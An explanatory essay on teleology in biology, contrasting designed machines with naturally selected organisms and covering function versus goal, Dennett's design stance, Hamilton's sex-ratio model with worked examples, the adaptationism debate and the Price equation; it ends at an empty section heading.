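# Selected Systems and Designed Systems: When Does Something Run According to a Purpose?

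## What does it mean to say that a system runs according to a purpose?

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. People explain machines this way when they say that a thermostat is there to keep a room warm, and biologists do the same with organisms when they say that a heart is for pumping blood or that a swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate. Such explanations are useful because someone who knows what a thing is for can often guess what its parts do and how it will behave without opening it up.

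A machine is a designed system, which means that an agent chose its parts with an end in mind and predicted what those parts would do. An organism is a selected system, whose features are present because earlier variants that had them left more copies. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how far a purpose supports the same inferences in both cases. The disagreement is harder to settle because "purpose" can mean what a maker intended, the effect for which selection kept a part, or the end state towards which a system steers.

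### Intention, function and goal

Intention, function and goal are all easy to identify in a household thermostat, which Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives as an example of what is arguably a goal-directed system. A common type contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. The strip bends as the room heats up, and at a set temperature it breaks an electrical contact and the heating stops. When the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the contact again. The maker intended the room to be comfortable. The strip's function, as Tugby puts it, is to gauge temperature. The device's goal, meaning the end state it reaches from varied starting points and despite disturbance, is a particular temperature. If someone opens a window, for example, the heating runs for longer.

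In a well-placed thermostat the intention, the function and the goal agree, so one word seems to cover all three, but they can differ. If someone mounts the thermostat above a radiator, the room gets cold, because the device regulates the temperature of its own strip, which is now warmer than the air around the sofa. Nothing inside the device has changed, and the maker still intended a comfortable room. The maker's intention and the device's goal agreed only in the conditions that the maker foresaw.

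An organism has no maker, so its functions need some other basis. On the standard account, the function of a part is the effect that explains why selection kept it (the "selected effect" sense). Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped ancestors survive and reproduce and the noise did not. A 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright turned the debate in this direction, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's idea. The philosopher Millikan defines a thing's "proper function" by its history rather than merely by its present properties or dispositions. On this view, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, so it counts as defective.

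In *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, Christensen and Bickhard object strongly to the reliance on history. Millikan accepts that an accidental molecule-for-molecule double of something with functions would have none itself, because it lacks the history. Yet the double would behave exactly as the original does, so having a function in this sense makes no causal difference to what a thing does now. Christensen and Bickhard add that the account is based only on whether selection favoured a trait, so mild shortsightedness is no less a dysfunction than total heart failure. The account also works poorly for old, deeply embedded parts that do several jobs, where "why is it there?" and "what does it do?" have different answers.

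These objections limit what one may infer from selected-effect functions but do not rule them out, and Christensen and Bickhard grant that history explains much about how organisms work. A selected-effect function is a fact about the past. It is good evidence about present behaviour so long as that past shaped the mechanism now at work and conditions have not changed much since.

Goals belong to a different category from functions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only a process or behaviour can have a goal, meaning an end state it heads towards. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often look identical, as when a bird dances to attract a mate.

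Wright found a case in which a behaviour's goal and its function differ. Freshwater plankton change their depth through the day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the animals roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue to which the animals respond, but selection probably favoured the movement for some other benefit correlated with light intensity, such as avoiding predators, rather than for oxygen.

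Light is then a proxy, meaning something a system responds to that went along with the selection criterion in the selecting conditions. The selection criterion is whatever decides which variants persist, here reproductive success. The selecting conditions are the circumstances in which the variants competed, here lakes where the brightness of the water was a fair guide to its danger. In such a lake, an animal that adjusts its depth to the light also avoids predators, so an observer cannot tell from its movements whether it is responding to the light or to the predators. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, animals that use light as their cue will keep adjusting their depth to the lamp, although they gain nothing by it, and a prediction based only on the function of avoiding predators would be wrong.

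Okasha also narrows the class of cases in which goal and function differ. Wright thought that a function could be a consequence of a goal as well as a correlate of it. Suppose that a behaviour *b* brings about a goal state *g*, which brings about a consequence *c* that raises fitness. Then *g* also raises fitness, through *c*, and calling *c* rather than *g* "the" function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly separate only if they usually occur together but can occur apart.

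### Bounded purpose

Much of people's confidence in a machine's purpose comes from the limits on that purpose. A "bounded purpose" (a working term, not an established one) is an end that someone can state beforehand along with its limits, which are the conditions in which it applies, what counts as success, and that nothing further is pursued. A thermostat might have the bounded purpose of keeping a living room within a degree of 20°C, provided that the heating works and nobody has mounted the device over a radiator. Once the room is at 20°C, the thermostat has succeeded. It does not go on to secure the household's fuel supply, and an owner who knows its purpose has no reason to watch for that.

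Reproductive success has no comparable limits. Nobody stated it in advance as an end for organisms to reach, and no amount of it is enough, because selection compares variants with one another. A lineage that averages two surviving offspring is gradually outnumbered by one that averages three. A single behaviour can come much closer to having a limit. A salmon's homing, for example, ends when it reaches a particular place upstream. Whether a goal is bounded is therefore a separate question from whether the criterion that produced it is bounded, and anyone who claims that an organism "runs according to a purpose" needs to specify whether they mean the goal or the criterion.

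### How selection differs from foresight

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of what selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in success: these variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
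3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how little they require. Inheritance may occur through genes, other material in the cell or culture, and the "individuals" may be molecules, cells or whole populations. Resources don't even have to be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster.

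Experiments by the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, which Lewontin reviews, show the process in a very simple form. The researchers mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, some of which replicated faster than the original under particular conditions. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, 41 minutes of unrestricted growth would increase the ratio of mutant to original about 1,400-fold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The experimenters chose the inhibitor, but nobody specified the molecule that would resist it.

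Foresighted design works in the opposite order from selection. A designer starts with an end, predicts what parts that do not yet exist would do, and discards the poor ones before building them. An engineer can build a bridge to withstand a flood that has never happened, and can reject a dozen drafts that would have collapsed. Selection acts only on variants that already exist, and sorts them by their results in conditions that have already arisen.

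Many writers nonetheless treat selection as a stand-in for a designer. As Christensen and Bickhard reconstruct the reasoning, selection plays the role of a designer's intentions because it explains why the parts of an organism fit together, just as a plan in somebody's mind explains why the parts of an artifact do. They object that the analogy assumes much of what it should explain. Selection can favour a trait only where there is already a coherent organism with a workable way of life, so some of an organism's organisation may have sources other than selection. Their objection does not settle how closely the products of selection resemble the products of design. That resemblance needs separate evidence because it does not follow from the three conditions.

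### Teleonomy, and how to recognise a goal

When T. H. Huxley first read *On the Origin of Species*, he concluded that Darwin had dealt teleology its deathblow. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) describes how many evolutionists nevertheless went on believing in orthogenesis, the theory that an intrinsic drive pushes lineages in a set direction. The theory collapsed only with the evolutionary synthesis of the 1940s. By then competent biologists had given up the idea that evolution itself aims at anything, but they still had to describe animals that seemed to pursue goals.

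In 1958, Colin Pittendrigh suggested the term "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without implying that a future end acts as a cause. Pittendrigh claimed to have invented the word, but Hennig has found the adjective used in a very similar way about twenty years earlier. The distinction behind the term has lasted better than the term itself. Evolution follows no plan, but the organisms it produces may still pursue goals.

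The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined teleonomy more precisely. As Okasha summarises the view, a teleonomic process has an endpoint, at which it stops, and an evolved program that encodes the goal and guides the process there. Examples are a bacterium swimming towards more oxygen and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. An endpoint alone is not enough. Mayr remarks that a rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but that this ending is not a goal. The program exists before the process begins, so the account does not require backward causation. Mayr allowed that learning can modify some programs, which he called "open". He avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants because he thought they attributed human psychology to them.

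The philosopher Ernest Nagel instead tried to identify goals by behaviour. He objected that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal in any ordinary sense, and that people recognise goals without ever seeing a program. By Okasha's account, Nagel relied chiefly on two tests. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it stays on course despite outside disturbance because changes inside it compensate. The human body passes both tests when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, and so does a thermostat when it maintains a temperature. However, a marble in a bowl also seems to pass, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there after a nudge. Nagel added a further requirement, "orthogonality", to exclude results of simple physical law,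 but Okasha finds it somewhat obscure.

Okasha doubts both accounts. Against Mayr, Okasha argues that the genome is reactive and its effects depend heavily on environmental triggers, so "program" is at best a metaphor. The objection to Nagel is that behaviour doesn't settle which end a process is directed at, and the end state may not even be reachable, as when a salmon heads for the stream where it hatched but the stream has dried up. Okasha tentatively suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the end. The system would compare this state with its actual condition and act to bring the two together. The setting on a thermostat's dial is perhaps the simplest thing that could play this role. If goal-directed processes turn out to share no such mechanism, Okasha is prepared to conclude that they form no natural class. An embryo's growth and a bird's migration may have little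 in common except that people readily see aims in both.

Nagel's tests remain useful for predicting behaviour even if they fail as a definition. An experimenter can narrow down what a system steers towards by disturbing it in enough different ways, and Wright's artificial lamps are an experiment of this kind. The tests only show what the system steers towards now, so finding its function requires a separate inquiry into its past.

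### The two positions

Many biologists and philosophers hold that organisms run according to purposes in much the way machines do, even though nobody designed them. Over many generations, selection removes variants whose parts do their jobs badly and leaves traits that suit each other and their surroundings. One can then predict what an organism will do by assuming it does what it is designed to do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance. Okasha adds that organisms mostly suppress their internal conflicts, so their traits serve one overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. If this position is right, parts should have identifiable jobs, and damage to one part should mainly disable the job it does. Goals should agree with functions and with one another. In new conditions, an organism should behave like a machine used outside its specification. It should work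 where the new conditions are like the old ones, and elsewhere it should falter or stop without pursuing a different goal.

Their opponents draw a different conclusion from the same process. They argue that selection keeps whatever happened to succeed, and favours tidiness only where it contributes to success. Jobs should therefore often overlap, with some parts doing several and some jobs spread over several parts. Conflicts should persist where selection acts on more than one thing at once. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle spreads at the expense of the normal one inside the cell, although a fungus that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Goals should tend to settle on proxies, which leads to goal divergence, a difference between a system's goals and the criterion by which it was selected. In new conditions, a system may therefore keep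 pursuing its goal competently after that goal has stopped bringing the benefit for which selection favoured it, as when plankton keep adjusting their depth to a lamp.

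## Why treat organisms as machines that run as designed?

The main argument for treating organisms as machines that run as designed is that it yields good predictions, some of them numerical. Defenders of this approach claim that it succeeds far more often than it would if selection left organisms as collections of lucky accidents. That claim is compatible with some failures, such as plankton that follow a lamp.

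### The design stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can work out its future from its material state and the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that it was built to do something and will do it (the design stance), or attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act sensibly on them (the intentional stance). Someone who takes the design stance toward an alarm clock set for seven expects it to ring at seven, and need not know whether a spring or a battery drives it. A physicist could make the same prediction from the clock's parts, but with far more work. The design stance is riskier, though, because its prediction fails if the clock is broken.

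Organisms had no designer, so Dennett uses natural selection to justify treating them as machines that run as designed. Selection keeps traits because of what they do, so a trait can exist for a reason that nobody had in mind.

Dennett calls a reason "free-floating" when it explains an organism's behavior even though the organism doesn't know it. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest because this removes competitors for its foster parents' food, though the chick presumably has no idea of this. A biologist who knows the reason can also guess that the chick will try to push out rival hatchlings.

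Knowing what a mechanism is for can help explain things that a description of how it works leaves out. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual circuits that are very sensitive to patterns with left-right symmetry. Someone who traced the wiring would conclude that the circuit detects symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, the things with this symmetry were mostly other animals facing the viewer. If he is right, the circuit is a quick, simple alarm for being watched. That would explain why a fish turns towards such a pattern and prepares to flee, and why a harmless symmetrical object can set off the alarm too.

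Dennett accepts that reasons of this kind may be indefinite. He imagines a coin detector built for American quarters and shipped to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas of the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside it has changed, but if its new owner chose it because it accepts balboas, Dennett says it now detects balboas and accepting a quarter counts as an error. Selection leaves no design documents that could settle such questions for organisms. Where two accounts of a part's function fit equally well, Dennett concludes that neither is the true one. Many supporters of selected-effect functions would prefer a stricter view, but this indefiniteness makes prediction little harder. For example, the panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone, but the animal still obviously grips bamboo with it.

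### The sex ratio as a test

Biologists can test the assumption that organisms are well designed by using it to predict a number and then measuring it. This is a better test than finding a reason for a trait they have already observed, because such reasons are easy to think of. They have done this most successfully with the proportion of sons that mothers produce.

Most species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, credits the geneticist Ronald Fisher with the first explanation. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons then have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads, and its advantage fades as the numbers approach equality. The reverse happens when females are scarce, so the population settles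 at 1:1. More exactly, parents as a whole end up putting equal effort into sons and daughters.

Darwin came close to this argument in 1871. Seger and Stubblefield recount in *Models of sex ratio evolution* that he withdrew it in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* and left the problem to the future. He may have struggled partly because he confused what benefits a parent with what benefits the species. A herd with one bull for every twenty cows can grow faster than one that is half bulls, so an engineer who wanted a fast-growing herd would not choose equal numbers. The 1:1 ratio looks well designed only if the selection criterion is each parent's success relative to other parents.

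Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton considered insects for which this is false. In his model, *n* females settle on an isolated patch of food, such as the body of a host insect, and lay their eggs there. The offspring mate at random within the patch, and no male mates successfully anywhere else. The mated females then fly off to compete for new patches.

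To find the best share of sons, suppose that every mother lays the same number of eggs. One mother makes a share *x* of hers sons, and each of the others makes a share *y*. Her success depends on the mated females that leave the patch. Each one counts once for her own mother and once for the mother of her mate. For each egg that she lays, the mother's score is

*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* / (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]

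The first term is her daughters. The second is her sons' share of all the males in the patch, multiplied by the number of females available to them. The population is stable when a mother who departs slightly from what the others do gains nothing by it. To find that point, differentiate *W* with respect to *x*, set *x* equal to *y*, and require the result to be zero:

−1 − 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)/(*ny*) = 0

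The −1 is the daughter she gives up when she makes one more egg a son. The −1/*n* is the loss to her sons, who now have one female fewer to mate with. The last term is what she gains because her sons make up a larger share of the males. Solving for *y* gives

*y* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

This equals 1/4 for two mothers and 3/8 for four.

For example, suppose two mothers share a patch and lay 20 eggs each. If both have ten sons and ten daughters, each scores 20, with 10 for her daughters and 10 for her sons' matings. If one of them switches to five sons and fifteen daughters, her sons are a third of the males, but there are now 25 females. She scores 15 plus a third of 25, which is about 23.3, so equal numbers are not stable. If both have five sons and fifteen daughters, each scores 30. A mother who then changes to four or six sons scores about 29.8, so neither change helps her.

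Sons are scarce because brothers compete with each other for mates. When there are few mothers, an extra son takes many of his matings from his own brothers, while an extra daughter is another possible mate for them. With a single mother, the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise the daughters, since a patch with no males would fail. With many mothers, most of a son's rivals are unrelated to him, and the proportion of sons approaches Fisher's one half.

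The formula needs a correction for wasps, whose fertilised eggs become daughters and whose unfertilised eggs become sons. In a small patch some brothers mate with their sisters. A daughter can then inherit the same maternal genes twice, once directly from her mother and once through a father who is her mother's brother. A son has no father, so inbreeding does not make him any more closely related to his mother. With *n* mothers in each patch, this raises the value of a daughter relative to a son by a factor of 2*n*/(2*n* − 1), which is 4/3 for two mothers. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the stable ratio for both kinds of genetics. For wasps it is

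*y* = (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / [*n*(4*n* − 1)]

| Mothers in the patch | Share of sons, ordinary genetics | Share of sons, wasp genetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as will do | as few as will do |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| 8 | 0.438 | 0.423 |

The correction is small but always towards daughters. Neither formula contains a quantity that a researcher can adjust afterwards to improve the fit.

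The biologist John Werren tested the theory in the early 1980s on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. The males cannot fly and mostly mate where they emerge, so a host fits Hamilton's description of a patch well. When a female laid alone, only about a tenth of her offspring were sons, and the share rose when more females laid together.

Werren also studied what a female does when another has already laid on the same host. The two mothers should then behave differently. Suppose the first left 3 sons and 27 daughters, and ignore the genetic correction for simplicity. If the second female has only three eggs to lay and makes them all sons, they will be half of the males and can expect 13.5 of the 27 matings. If she makes them all daughters, they will account for only 3 matings. But if she has 30 eggs to lay, an all-male brood would be wasteful, and her best choice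 is six or seven sons. As predicted, Werren found that second females that laid relatively few eggs produced mostly sons, and that the proportion of sons fell as their share of the combined brood grew. It's hard to see how anyone would have guessed this pattern without asking what a well-designed mother would do.

*Female-biased sex ratios under local mate competition* (Taylor, 1993) reports that later experiments by Nadel and Luck confirmed the theory in another wasp from the chalcidoids, the large group that includes *Nasonia*.

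### Where the fit is good and where it is not

Fig wasps allow a comparison across species. A female enters a fig, pollinates some of the flowers inside and lays eggs in others. Her offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave to find figs of their own. A fig is therefore a natural patch, and the number of mothers that enter it is Hamilton's *n*.

Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, compared thirteen species. In broods from one or two mothers, the sex ratios agreed qualitatively with the theory and fit it best in the conditions each species met most often. Species whose females often shared figs adjusted better to a second mother than species whose females usually bred alone.

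This result supports the design view, but it also shows where the comparison with a designer fails. An engineer who knew Hamilton's formula could apply it to any number of mothers, even numbers no wasp had ever met. Selection had more opportunity to improve the wasps' behaviour in common situations than in rare ones, and none in situations their ancestors never met. The design stance should therefore work best under the conditions in which selection took place, and it becomes less reliable as conditions become more unusual.

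A wasp adjusts her proportion of sons without calculating anything. In some species a mother lays most of her sons early and her daughters later. When rivals use up the flowers, she lays fewer eggs in total, so the proportion of sons rises even if she has not detected the rivals. Many mothers may do something more elaborate. Greeff and Newman (2010) compared models of what a fig wasp responds to, and found that a model using both her own clutch size and her rival's explained the data 36 times better than one using only her own. Large clutches still contained fewer sons than the optimum, with a median selection coefficient of 0.01, or roughly one per cent of fitness.

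Mothers of the fig wasp *Ceratosolen arabicus* can make larger errors in their sex ratios when females of another species enter the same fig. These females should not count towards *n*, because their sons do not compete with the mother's sons for mates and their daughters are not suitable mates for her sons. But a mother who relies on crowding or clutch size as a cue cannot tell them from females of her own species.

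Averages can also make the design look better than it is. If half the mothers in a population produce too many sons and half too few, the mean may match the prediction although hardly any individual does. A matching mean shows that selection has pushed the population in the expected direction, but researchers have to measure what each mother does to find out how well designed she is.

### Does adaptationism explain too much?

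Adaptationism is the practice of treating most traits as adaptations and looking for the function of each. Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked it in a 1979 essay, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the triangular spaces left between rounded arches that support a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets them, and the artists at St Mark's in Venice filled them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect made the spaces for them.

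Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often make the visitor's mistake. They divide an organism into traits and propose a function for each, although some traits are by-products of how the body grows and others spread by chance or persist because development cannot easily produce anything else. If the proposed function turns out to be wrong, they propose another. If a trait seems poorly made, they call it the best compromise between competing demands. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection produces adaptations, but they objected that people who reason this way require only a plausible story, and so never have to consider that a trait might have no function.

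The geneticist and game theorist John Maynard Smith and the behavioural ecologist Geoffrey Parker answered criticism of this kind in a 1990 article, *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology*. They describe an optimality model as a set of definite assumptions about which options an animal has, what limits it, and how each option affects its fitness. Together, the assumptions imply a prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, at least one assumption is wrong. They do not treat the model as a test of whether organisms are optimal in general. Godfray et al. (1991) describe the same approach in research on how many eggs animals lay, where biologists use such models to predict traits and test those predictions by observation and experiment.

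The reply only partly answers the objection. When a prediction fails, researchers usually change an assumption about limits or fitness, and rarely conclude that the trait isn't an adaptation. For example, the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. In many later experiments, however, parents successfully raised more chicks than they had hatched themselves, which suggests that they were laying too few eggs. Biologists then added the assumption that a large brood reduces the parents' chances of surviving and breeding again.

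If the new assumption is right, parents with extra chicks should do worse in later seasons, and an experimenter can follow them to check. Gould and Lewontin could call the assumption a rescue, and they would be right if nobody checked it. It is fair to judge a new assumption by whether it predicts something besides the observation that prompted it. Hamilton's model meets this standard easily, because researchers can put one, two or eight females on a host and count the sons.

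The success of sex-ratio models may not generalise to most other traits. Seger and Stubblefield give three reasons why the models do so well. Simple mathematics can represent the relevant biology. Researchers can observe and measure the relevant factors, many of which vary within and between species. And the differences in fitness are often large, so selection acts strongly. Few traits share all three advantages. Nobody has a comparable formula for the shape of the human chin, for example, which Gould and Lewontin cite as a feature that may have no function of its own. The sex ratio shows that selection can produce precise design when conditions are favourable, but it is not evidence that most traits are equally precise. Mathematical proofs that organisms behave as if they maximise fitness don't establish this either, because they rest on assumptions that real populations may not meet.

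### Does an organism's purpose come from within?

Gould and Lewontin thought that adaptationists see too much purpose in organisms. Some philosophers object to the machine comparison for almost the opposite reason. They think it leaves out the purpose that organisms really have.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that a machine's purpose is extrinsic, meaning it serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism's purpose is intrinsic, because it acts on its own behalf to keep itself going. The pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant, which helps the machine run, and the running machine benefits its owner. An elephant's heart circulates blood, which benefits the elephant, but the elephant does not itself serve an owner or user. Nicholson concludes that the parts of an organism have functions but the whole organism does not, except when people have put it to use, as with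 farm animals.

Organisms and machines are made differently. A machine's parts exist before the machine does, and someone outside has to assemble them and replace them when they wear out, whereas an organism's parts make and maintain one another. Nicholson (2014) applies this difference to embryos in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*. A developing animal is already a living whole before it has a heart or a liver, and these organs form within it. Nicholson therefore rejects the idea that genes run on the body as software runs on a computer, since a computer doesn't build itself. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse draws a related contrast between the complexity of bodies and machines.

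Twentieth-century biologists and engineers tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by describing organisms as if they were artefacts. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, considers this backwards, because artefacts have purposes only through the agents who make or use them. On this account, a goal has to belong to an agent, and an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life. Explaining something by goals is then a distinct kind of explanation, which no account of causes can replace. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that all life involves agency, even in its most basic processes. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that any agency a machine appears to have reflects the people who made it.

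Dennett argues against giving so much weight to where a purpose comes from. He imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule for four centuries and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with rival robots without its owner's advice. It will form its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for the sleeper. Its purpose came from outside, but anyone who meets it will have to predict its behaviour from the goals it now has.

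Dennett adds that humans are in much the same position, as products of a process that favoured whatever copied genes. If the robot's purposes are second-hand because they originated outside it, human purposes are second-hand too. A defender of intrinsic purpose can point out that the robot doesn't produce its own parts, but that affects how the robot persists and doesn't make its plans any less its own.

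DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, challenge the claim that agency explains anything in biology beyond what mechanisms and selection already explain. They argue that goal-directedness is either adaptation, which selection explains, or the conscious pursuit of represented goals, which needs a complex nervous system and occurs in relatively few animals. They find nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a general notion of agency could explain. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept for talking about human behaviour, and that applying it to all life risks implying a hidden self-awareness.

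Part of DiFrisco and Gawne's case is that there is no good way, apart from selection, to identify the goals of organisms that cannot report what they want. By Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence, for example, death would be a goal of every multicellular organism. They illustrate the problem with *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding guts, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. The behaviour looks self-destructive to a human observer, and the only practical way to find out whether it is adaptive is to count offspring.

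The example is also awkward for Nicholson, who holds that an organism ultimately serves no purpose other than to maintain its own organisation. If that were a male *Antechinus*'s overall purpose, we would expect him to stop mating when his health begins to fail. He carries on and wrecks his own organisation, which makes sense given what selection favoured. Self-maintenance is a good guide to much of what organisms do, but selection is a better guide where self-maintenance conflicts with reproduction.

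DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that "the organism as a whole" can cause a particular process. An experimenter can change a protein, the temperature or the stiffness of a tissue and observe the effect, but cannot change the whole organism without changing its parts. An account of the signals between cells might help predict when a wound will fail to heal, but saying that wounds heal because healing is the animal's goal does not. Larger structures do influence smaller ones, and researchers can study this influence in the same way. For instance, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane helps open and close the channels in that membrane, and researchers can explain this without calling the voltage an agent.

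These arguments count most against Rosslenbroich and colleagues and against Nahas, who treat agency or goals as explanations in their own right. They count less against the claim that organisms build and maintain themselves, which DiFrisco and Gawne think can be explained without agency. Explaining goals mechanistically does not make them unreal, just as explaining temperature by molecular motion does not make temperature unreal. Bourrat and Barron (2026) note in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations by goals can be shorter and easier to use than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, although they may also leave things out.

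The two sides are closer on prediction than their language suggests. Nicholson accepts that the machine comparison is a useful research tool and denies only that it is a correct theory of what organisms are. The design stance needs the comparison only as a tool. It requires that selection has fitted parts to jobs, which can be true even if the parts grew from within. Nicholson also warns about which machine to imagine, since no ordinary machine replaces its own worn parts. But knowing that an organism maintains itself gives biologists only a rough idea of what to expect. Many lizards can regrow a lost tail, but a mouse cannot regrow a lost leg. To explain the difference, biologists have to study how each tissue responds to injury and what selection favoured in each lineage.

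## What does selection optimise, and how precisely?

Hamilton's model gives the best sex ratio for a wasp, but explaining what selection improves in general requires an account that holds for any trait in any population. George Price, a former chemist working at the Galton Laboratory in London, published one in 1970.

### The Price equation

The equation compares a set of parents with their offspring. Each parent has some measurable trait *z*, such as its height, and a fitness *w*, which here is simply the number of offspring it leaves. A bar over a letter stands for an average across the parents, and Δ stands for a change. Then

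*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

On the left, Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring, and *w̄* is the average number of offspring. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. This term weights each parent by its number of offspring, so a parent with ten counts ten times as much as a parent with one.

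*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. If *z*′ is the average trait value of a parent's offspring, then the average for the whole new generation is E(*wz*′)/*w̄*. Replacing *z*′ with *z* + Δ*z*, subtracting the old average *z̄*, and multiplying by *w̄* gives E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*, which is the covariance, plus E(*w*Δ*z*).

Suppose four plants are 10, 10, 20 and 20 cm tall, and the short ones leave one offspring each and the tall ones three. The average height is 15 cm and the average number of offspring is 2. The covariance is 35 − 30 = 5, so selection alone would raise the average height by 5/2, or 2.5 cm. If the short plants' offspring grow to 11 cm and the tall plants' offspring to 18 cm, the second term lowers the average by 1.25 cm, and the new generation averages 16.25 cm.

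*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the first term "selection" and the second "transmission". Frank stresses that the second term covers everything the first leaves out, including mutation, a new food supply or a lightning strike.

The equation follows from definitions, so it is true of every population and predicts nothing by itself. Frank reports a complaint by Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield that it can fool people into believing they have built a model. Other critics compare it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. The equation defines selection, but the covariance may change from one year to the next, so a biologist who wants to know what will happen has to add facts about who will survive and why.

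### Selection of a trait and selection for it

A covariance also does not show what caused the success. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* (Lehtonen and Otsuka, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which organisms' weight and fitness both depend on rainfall. Heavier individuals leave more offspring, but not because of their weight, so fattening one in a dry place would not give it more offspring.

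Such a trait need not spread. Suppose the tall plants in the earlier example stood in wetter soil, and plants do not inherit height. The covariance is still 5, but the offspring of both tall and short plants average 15 cm. The second term is therefore −5, and the population's average height does not change. A useless trait spreads through selection only if offspring inherit it along with something useful. This happens often, because one gene can have several effects and neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together.

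The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the distinction its usual names in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He describes a toy containing balls of several sizes and a series of levels whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls are all green, there is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size. Likewise, there was selection for hearts that pump blood, and this was also selection of hearts that thump, because pumping makes a thumping sound.

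The selected-effect account of function depends on this distinction, since a part's function has to be something that helped, and the organisms that reproduced most also had many traits that did not help. Counting offspring is therefore not enough to discover a function. Someone has to change the trait while holding everything else fixed, or have good grounds for predicting what would happen if they did. Lehtonen and Otsuka express this mathematically as the "causal derivative", which measures how a small change in a trait affects fitness through the causal paths from that trait to fitness. The causal derivative is zero for weight in their example of the rain-fed organisms.

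The opposite error is also possible, because a trait's effects on fitness can cancel out. Near Hamilton's stable sex ratio, for example, the gains and losses from an extra son balance, so mothers with slightly more or fewer sons do about equally well. Researchers who looked only for a covariance might conclude that selection does not act on the sex ratio, even though selection keeps it near that value.

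### Grafen's proof and Birch's criticism

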